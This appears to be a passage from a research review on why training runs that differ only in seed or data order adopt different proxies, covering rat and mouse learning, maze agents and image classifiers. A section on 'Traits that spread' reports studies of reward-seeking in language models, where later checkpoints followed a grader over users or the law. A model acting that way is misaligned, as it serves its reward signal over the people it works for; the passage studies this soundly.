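### Seeds matter near a tie

Features are rarely exactly equal. One may be larger, brighter or easier for a network to detect. Give feature i a signal strength s_i, so that the output is s₁a₁³ + s₂a₂³. Early in training, when the error is close to 1, each number grows at a rate of about 3s_i a_i². Solving this shows that the number would shoot upwards at a time of about

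1 / (3 × s_i × starting value of a_i).

The feature with the larger product of signal strength and starting value becomes large first and ends up supplying most of the output. Feature 2 starts at half the value of feature 1, so it needs a signal about twice as strong to match feature 1 (2.02 times as strong in this example). At 2.1 times the strength, feature 2 ends up supplying 96 per cent of the output, and at 1.9 times, less than 1 per cent.

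If starting values always fall between 0.01 and 0.02, no feature can start at more than twice the value of another, so a feature whose signal is comfortably more than twice as strong wins in every run. The seed matters more when the signals are closer in strength. If starting values are equally likely anywhere in that range, the weaker feature wins in about 8 per cent of runs when the other signal is 1.5 times as strong, and in about 37 per cent when it is 1.1 times as strong.

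This could explain why some procedures produce the same shortcut in every run while others produce different shortcuts in different runs. It also suggests why even sign-trackers went to the cup when Meyer, Cogan and Robinson replaced the lever with a tone. The lever may attract a rat about as strongly as the cup does, while a tone that comes from no graspable object may attract it much less. The rat models can also explain that result, so it doesn't favor either them or the calculation.

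In shallower networks, feature 2 can overcome its late start with a smaller advantage in signal strength. Its signal needs to be only about 17 per cent stronger with two layers, and about 1 per cent stronger with one.

Some evidence from real networks fits the calculation. Zhao and colleagues trained language models to form questions, and the six-layer models divided much more sharply between two rules than the three-layer ones. But the networks differed in more than depth, because larger models can also represent more complicated rules.

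The colour-maze agents fit the theory less well. They had many layers, and choosing between the red and green channels was much like choosing between two identical features, yet many agents used both. One possible reason is the size of the starting weights. With three layers and starting values of 0.010 and 0.009, the final split is about 99.9 to 0.1. With 0.50 and 0.45, which have the same ratio, it is only 63 to 37, because the network nearly solves the task before the larger value can get far ahead. Nobody has checked whether this explains the maze agents.

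The calculation also leaves out the order of the data. Its two features are identical on every example, so the order can't favour either one. In real training, one feature might by chance be clearer in the first few hundred examples and so get a head start. This would be consistent with Jordan's finding that changing only the data order makes test scores vary as much as changing every source of randomness.

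### A deep network for mice

Liebana and colleagues used this kind of theory to explain why an early habit of turning the wheel left or right predicted whether one of their mice would later use the patches on both sides or only one.

The network in their model has two layers of adjustable weights. Its inputs are the left patch, the right patch and a constant signal that stands for everything that doesn't change between trials, such as the sound that cues the mouse to respond. Its outputs are the expected rewards for choosing left and for choosing right.

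During training, this network passes near a series of saddle points. A saddle point is a set of weights at which training makes no change on average, but a small push in the right direction restarts improvement. Progress slows near each saddle point, and where a run goes next depends on which one it is near.

Suppose a simulated mouse happens to get a few more rewards for choosing right than for choosing left. It first links the constant signal to choosing right, so it chooses right on most trials regardless of what is on the screen. This gives it many chances to learn that choosing right is rewarded when the right patch is present, but few chances to learn about the left patch. Its general preference for the right then weakens, and it begins to choose left whenever the right patch is missing, so it becomes accurate without learning to use the left patch.

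Simulated mice with a weaker early habit learned to use both patches. Simulated mice that failed to learn the task stayed near the early saddle points, and the same may have happened to the 10 real mice that never reached 70 per cent accuracy. When Liebana and colleagues let only one layer of weights change, the one-sided strategies disappeared and all the simulated mice resembled the balanced ones. This agrees with the calculation, in which a single layer doesn't amplify a small head start.

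The simulated mice, though, differed in their settings as well as slightly in their starting weights. Each had its own learning rate and its own degree of randomness in choosing. The network's wiring also matters. A version in which every input connected to every unit in the middle layer couldn't reproduce the mice's behaviour, so depth alone isn't enough.

Liebana and colleagues also tested the model's account of learning in the brain. They recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in learning actions. In one-sided mice, dopamine rose when the patch they used appeared but responded much less to the other patch, even when the mice were equally accurate on both sides. In five mice, suppressing dopamine release there throughout training kept accuracy at around 50 per cent.

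The team also triggered dopamine release after wrong choices in five other mice that had already become one-sided. This made the mice less accurate on trials with the patch they used but did not affect the other trials. Giving them water after wrong choices changed their behaviour on all kinds of trial. A network with a single prediction error could reproduce the way the mice learned, but not this difference between dopamine and water. To reproduce the difference, the model needed one prediction error for the patches and another for the constant signal. Lesaint and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from rats, where a prediction error changes the value of either the lever or the cup, but not both.

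Settings and starting points can be hard to tell apart. For example, Pan-Vazquez and colleagues found lopsided dopamine responses in mice before training. If the stronger response lasts, it works like a stronger signal, which is a setting, but if it matters only in the first sessions, it works like a head start, which is a starting point. In the three-layer calculation, the winner depends on the product of the setting and the starting point, so we can't tell from the outcome which one was responsible.

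An experimenter could test which explanation fits rats better by creating the head start. For example, some rats might begin with a few sessions that draw them to the lever, then join the others for ordinary training. In HeiDI, V and W settle at levels fixed by the two saliences, so the effect of the early sessions should fade, whereas it should last if rats learn more like a deep network.

### Is randomness enough?

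Published results usually leave out the variation between simulated learners, so it can't be compared with variation between animals. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, object that papers on reinforcement learning typically report only the best agent or the average over seeds. Engineers have good reason to do this, but a biologist who does it loses the individual differences on which natural selection acts.

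They list random seeds as a possible counterpart of the chance events in an animal's development, but call it "unclear whether randomness alone can consistently produce wide-ranging inter-individual differences" like those in animals. One of their reasons is that researchers who want varied agents usually reward novelty or diversity directly. This is fairly weak evidence, since those researchers often want far more variety than a population of rats would show.

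A better reason to doubt it comes from the rat models. Cinotti and colleagues simulated rats that made random choices and so had different histories. Apart from ω, these rats shared the same settings, and their average prediction errors varied very little. Randomness has lasting effects only if something in the learning process preserves or amplifies them.

Depth is one way to amplify them, and Govoni and colleagues describe another, the "hot stove effect". Someone who burns a hand on a stove may avoid all stoves and never discover that most are cold. Likewise, an agent that gets a bad result from a good option can stop trying it and so never correct its low estimate of that option. The simulated mice that rarely chose left had a similar problem. An image classifier can't have this problem, because it sees the same photographs whatever it answers. This may be one reason Jordan's fully trained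 networks differed so little on ordinary test images.

Changing the seed was enough to make the colour-maze agents differ, at least when two cues served equally well. It is still unknown whether changing the seed can produce differences as broad as those between animals. Govoni and colleagues present no new experiment. Some of them had earlier found that simulated evolution produced a range of equally successful strategies, but the group notes that nobody has tested whether the same variety would appear among agents that each learn from their own experience.

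## Predicting which proxy a run will adopt

Before any training, a researcher can try to predict what share of runs will adopt each candidate proxy. Once a run has its seed, they can try to predict which proxy that run will adopt, and after training, how the network will behave in untested situations.

Answering one of these questions may not help much with the others. Researchers can predict from a selectively bred rat's pedigree that it will probably become a sign-tracker, but not whether it will be an exception. Five days of lever training are enough to identify one rat's preference, but they don't show how its littermates would have turned out.

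### What a finished network prefers

Prediction is easiest once training has finished, because an experimenter can then test the network as often as necessary. Brown and Young asked how well the results of some tests predict the results of others.

They trained twelve agents in mazes of eight by eight squares, each to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. Every test maze held two objects. The tests added one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on as a goal, which brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes.

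Training had rewarded these agents for reaching a single object, so they might have chosen erratically between two. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess players have Elo ratings. If the objects' scores are V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means a 91 per cent chance. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly identified the object that the agent chose more often in 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs, where guessing would get half right.

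An agent's choices therefore nearly follow a single ranking, which a tester can learn without trying every pair. But the fitting used about 17 of the 23 pairs that include each object, so the predictions were for new pairings of familiar objects. The objects also share colours and shapes. As with the BERT networks and the colour-maze agents, preferences carried over between tests that involved the same cues. The result doesn't show that these tests can predict whether an agent would prefer an object to a fixed location.

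### From training history to preferences

Brown and Young also tried to predict the agents' choices from their training history alone. On average, an agent's preferences followed the shape of its training goal more than the colour, which agrees with earlier research on image classifiers but not with the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. Even in these mazes, though, some colours had more influence than some shapes. In Brown and Young's fitted model, a cross has a strength of 8.9 and red has 4.5, but a diamond has only 3.5. Predicting which cue an agent will follow therefore requires knowing the particular colours and shapes.

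Preferences from the first stage of training tended to last through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger, and the agent learned less about the second goal's new features.

Brown and Young account for these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. Each object has a list, φ, of ten ones and zeros that records its colour and shape. The agent's value for the object is

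v = φ · Sw,

where S, the saliency matrix, controls how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. If a maze holds objects a and b, the predicted chance that the agent reaches a first is

e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)).

The 1 stands for running out of time without reaching either.

In simulated training on one goal, p is the chance of reaching it, and w changes step by step to increase

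J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The second term rewards some uncertainty, so the simulated agent never becomes perfect. Every step moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, and the slope reaches zero when the goal's value is 1/τ. If w₀ is the starting list and v₀ is the goal's starting value, training ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − v₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

In other words, training raises the goal's value to a fixed level and then stops. Other objects gain value according to how similar they are to the goal, with similarity measured by SSᵀ. The published fit has τ = 0.698, which puts the final level at 1.43. For an agent that trains on a red cross, the fitted numbers give:

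| Object | Value before training | Share of the goal's gain | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross (the goal) | −1.38 | 100% | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 63% | 0.57 |
| Red ring | −2.03 | 25% | −1.34 |

When the maze contains a blue cross and a red ring, this agent should reach the cross first 58 per cent of the time, the ring first 9 per cent of the time, and neither 33 per cent of the time.

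If the agent then trains further on the blue cross, the cross's value has only 0.86 left to gain, about a third of the 2.62 it would gain in an untrained agent. Psychologists call this effect blocking when it occurs in animals. An animal that already expects food after one cue learns little about a second cue that later appears alongside it. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of such learning.

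The full fit used a single set of 57 numbers for all 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted choices better than several alternatives, including one based only on an agent's latest goal. When the team fitted the model only to agents with one goal, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the goals did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the clearest individual cases suggest.

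Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which is the main weakness of their study for questions about seed variation. They argue that the many combinations of colour and shape play a similar role to repeated seeds. This helps with averages, since a quirk in one cross-trained agent should matter little among many. However, all eight copies of a first-stage agent inherit its quirks, so an accident in one of the twelve first-stage runs could look like an effect of that agent's goal.

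The method also makes the same prediction for every seed. If half the runs favoured one object and half favoured the other, its best prediction would be an agent with no preference, which might not describe any of them. Training ten agents on each of a few goals would show how much of the remaining error comes from the seed.

### Traits that spread

Developers of language models face a similar question about which habits reinforcement learning will strengthen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. One such trait is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and acts accordingly.

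*Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to explain why. The model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. In the simplest version of that equation, p is the share of answers that involve reward-seeking, g is how much more reward those answers earn on average, and

dp/dt = g p(1 − p).

The log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p/(1 − p)), then rise at the rate g. They must rise by 4.6 for the share to grow from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and by 9.2 if it starts at 0.01 per cent, so a trait that starts out rarer must keep its advantage for longer to reach the same share.

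It may not last, because the language model is also learning to do each task without thinking about reward. At first it gets far more practice at this, since it produces nearly all its answers that way. Once those answers earn as much as reward-seeking ones, g is zero and reward-seeking stops spreading. With many tasks, though, reward-seeking learned on one can help on the others, so it may take over before the task-specific methods catch up. In the simulations, the number of tasks needed for this rises as the starting share of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

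This depends on reward-seeking either starting with an advantage or being quick to learn, and on it carrying over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill. *Physics of RL* describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, such as the assumption that improving at a task in one way never helps the model do it in the other. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also stresses the state of a model before reinforcement learning, since behaviours that are already common can become more common as training reinforces them.

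Evidence from language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of a model from different stages of one training run and taught them that its grader and another authority, such as its users or the law, called for different behavior. Copies from later stages followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ, and without repeated training runs of either, the seed remains one possible explanation.

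### One changed bit

None of these methods distinguishes one seed from another. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) gives a strong reason to doubt that examining a run's starting weights would distinguish them either.

In one study, researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. The sources were the starting weights, the order of the images, their random cropping and flipping, and tiny inconsistencies in the software that does the arithmetic. All four had nearly the same effect. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points across runs, and two networks typically labelled 10 to 11 per cent of images differently.

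The software inconsistencies don't depend on the seed, so two runs with the same seed can produce different networks unless the experimenter turns on a mode that always does the arithmetic in the same way. In these experiments, that mode reduced speed by about 15 per cent.

Summers and Dinneen then changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, two networks that differed only by this change were 41.3 and 30.9 per cent accurate. Both finished at about 90 per cent. Over many runs, such one-bit changes produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined. Jordan confirmed the finding but found that it depended on how long training lasted.

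A catalogue of seeds and their outcomes would therefore be little use, since even a software update that rounded numbers differently could make it wrong. The instability also seems to require depth. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a single-layer network, it stayed close to the unchanged version throughout training.

But these experiments measured accuracy and the labels of individual images, not proxies. Most of the variation in accuracy between Jordan's fully trained networks was luck on particular images, and a preference for one cue over another may be steadier. In the calculation with two identical features, the network comes to rely on the feature with the larger starting value, so a change in the tenth decimal place matters only if the two starting values are almost equal.

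An experimenter could test this with the maze agents by taking a run that produced a strong preference for green lines, changing one bit of its starting weights in each of 100 copies, and training all the copies on the same mazes. If nearly all of them preferred green, the starting weights and mazes would determine the preference, and it could in principle be predicted before training. If the copies varied as much as runs with different seeds do, the only way to learn the outcome would be to complete the run. In the crossed experiment by Yang and Park, a run's starting weights didn't indicate how well they would do with other data orders, which gives some reason to expect that prediction will be difficult.

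Reinforcement learning can also amplify chance differences between runs in ways that training on a fixed set of images can't. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small chat model using its own ratings of its answers, from 0 to 9, as the reward. All 60 runs, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the rating, started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, one kind professed loyalty to the Party, and another produced strings of hyphenated words.

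Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward is unusually free to drift. Ordinary reinforcement learning would correct many of these habits, but luck could still affect whether a rare one ever appears during training. Each of Zhong's training steps used 64 answers. At that rate, a behaviour that begins in one answer in 10,000 has a 53 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 100 steps. Training could therefore begin to reinforce it at quite different times in two runs that start from identical models.

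### Signs during a run

The early part of a run may be a better predictor of its proxy than the starting weights are. How much better depends on when the proxy becomes fixed, and the evidence on that seems contradictory at first.

Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for varying numbers of passes through the data, then let random factors differ between them. After 50 identical passes out of 500, the networks' final accuracy varied nearly as much as if those factors had differed from the start, which suggests that the beginning of training is not decisive. The variation shrank only gradually as the identical period grew longer.

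Jonathan Frankle and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2020. They copied partly trained image networks and trained the copies on the same data in different orders. Copies made after an early point in training ended up in the same loss basin.

Both results can be right, because two networks in the same basin can still label many images differently. Whether a run's basin predicts its proxy may depend on the system. In the BERT experiments, the basin largely determined the proxy, and networks already near the middle of a cluster tended to move closer to the middle as training continued. In other systems, networks in the same basin might adopt different proxies, and early commitment to a basin would then not help predict which one a run adopts.

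An experimenter can test directly whether a run has settled on a proxy by stopping it partway, training several copies to the end with different data orders, and probing them all. If the copies adopt the same proxy, the run had probably settled on it by the split. Splitting a run into five copies a tenth of the way through takes as much compute as 4.6 full runs, since the copies share only the first tenth. This is practical for a maze agent but not for a large language model.

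Extrapolating from early training would take less compute. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied how weights change when reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning. One pattern dominated the changes and grew along a nearly straight path. The team estimated the final weights by extending that path from a short early period, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. The findings covered 13 models and 10 training algorithms.

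A developer could, in principle, extrapolate a run in this way and then probe the resulting model before finishing the real one. But Cai and colleagues predicted performance, and two models can perform equally well while following different proxies. A straight-line extrapolation would also miss sudden changes of strategy. Many of the agents that Elliott and colleagues trained went to the corner before they learned to go to the cheese, and an extrapolation from that stage would probably have predicted an agent that went to the corner.

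### How many runs are enough

Without a reliable early sign, researchers can only complete several runs and count how many follow each proxy. The rarer the outcome they want to find, the more runs they need.

Suppose that one run in 500 follows an unusual proxy, which is about how often the colour-maze experiments produced an agent that strongly preferred the white gem. The chance that at least one such run turns up among n runs is

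1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ.

For 100 runs, this is 18 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 1,500 runs, more than most experiments on seeds have used.

The opposite problem is to judge the whole population from very few runs. Suppose that before any training, every possible share of runs with a given proxy, from 0 to 1, seems equally likely. After one run has adopted that proxy, the probability that the true share is below x is x². The middle 95 per cent of this distribution extends from √0.025 to √0.975, or from 0.16 to 0.99. The same reasoning applies when several runs all adopt the same proxy:

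| Runs, all with the same proxy | Chance that the next run adopts it too | 95% interval for its share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 86% | 0.54 to 0.996 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.72 to 0.998 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.96 to 0.9997 |

The first row applies to a developer who has pretrained a model only once. Even if exhaustive tests showed which proxy that model follows, the share of runs that would adopt the same proxy could plausibly be almost anything above a sixth.

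The assumption that every share is equally likely can be disputed. A single run is more informative if most procedures lead nearly all their runs to the same proxy, as they should when one cue is much easier to learn than the others. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice that gives more weight to shares near 0 and 1, raises the chance in the first row from 67 to 75 per cent.

Fewer runs are enough when the differences form a continuum and the researcher only wants to measure their spread. If preferences roughly follow a bell curve, ten runs can estimate the standard deviation with a typical error of about 25%. Ten runs will still usually miss a rare agent whose preferences fall far outside the curve.

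### Making runs agree

A developer who can't predict which proxy a run will adopt may prefer to make all the runs alike. Ordinary training settings have some effect on how much runs differ. Doubling the learning rate of Jordan's image classifiers from the best value he had found made the distribution-wise variance about five times as large. Removing the random changes to training images reduced average accuracy to the same level as removing 80 per cent of the images, but it made accuracy vary more between runs.

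In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim for agreement between runs. Their agents estimate Q, the expected future reward from each action, and choose an action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α). A higher temperature, α, makes the choice more random. At a low temperature, even small differences between two runs' estimates can produce opposite behaviour.

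Their rule raises the temperature, α, wherever the runs disagree. For each situation, let D be the largest difference between the two runs' estimates for any action. The rule sets α to the larger of D/κ and a fixed minimum, where κ is the amount of disagreement the designer will tolerate. The two policies then differ by at most 2κ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

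The proof uses the definition of the KL divergence as the average logarithm of the ratio between the two runs' probabilities for an action. One part of that logarithm is the difference between their Q estimates divided by α, which the rule limits to κ. The other part comes from the totals that each run's probabilities are divided by so that they add up to 1. Each term in one total is within a factor of e^κ of the matching term in the other, so this part is also at most κ.

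Suppose one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.6, and another values them at 0.6 and 1.0. With α at 0.1, the first run chooses the first action 98 per cent of the time and the second run chooses it 2 per cent of the time, so the KL divergence between them is 3.9. D is 0.4, so if κ is 0.5 the rule raises α to 0.8. The runs then choose the first action 62 and 38 per cent of the time, and the divergence falls to 0.12, well below the limit of 1.

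The drawback is that both runs now choose more randomly. Hussing and colleagues show that this should be temporary in an idealised setting where the two runs share a temperature. As the runs learn, their estimates converge, so the temperature falls and both runs approach the best policy, with a small error remaining because the temperature has a minimum.

A real run doesn't have access to another run's estimates, so the practical version, called QED, trains two critics within each run and uses their disagreement as a stand-in for disagreement between runs. It compares the critics only on actions the agent is likely to take, because their estimates for unfamiliar actions can be very wrong. On 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a cheetah-like figure run, QED reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 and the variance of their rewards by about half. Performance stayed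 competitive, though the agents needed somewhat more training experience.

This is strong evidence that runs can behave more alike than they usually do. Govoni and colleagues would consider some of the lost variety worth keeping for biology, but someone who has to test and maintain a robot would normally be glad to lose it.

However, QED may do little about proxies, because it compares policies in the situations that agents meet during training. When the cheese is always in the corner, a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker can make the same moves and expect the same rewards, so the rule has no disagreement to act on.

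All the runs could agree on a probe without having learned the intended goal. If a method made every agent prefer the corner, the next run would be easy to predict, but every agent would still miss the cheese. To change which goal the runs share, training has to include enough mazes where going to the corner earns less reward, as it did in some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments.
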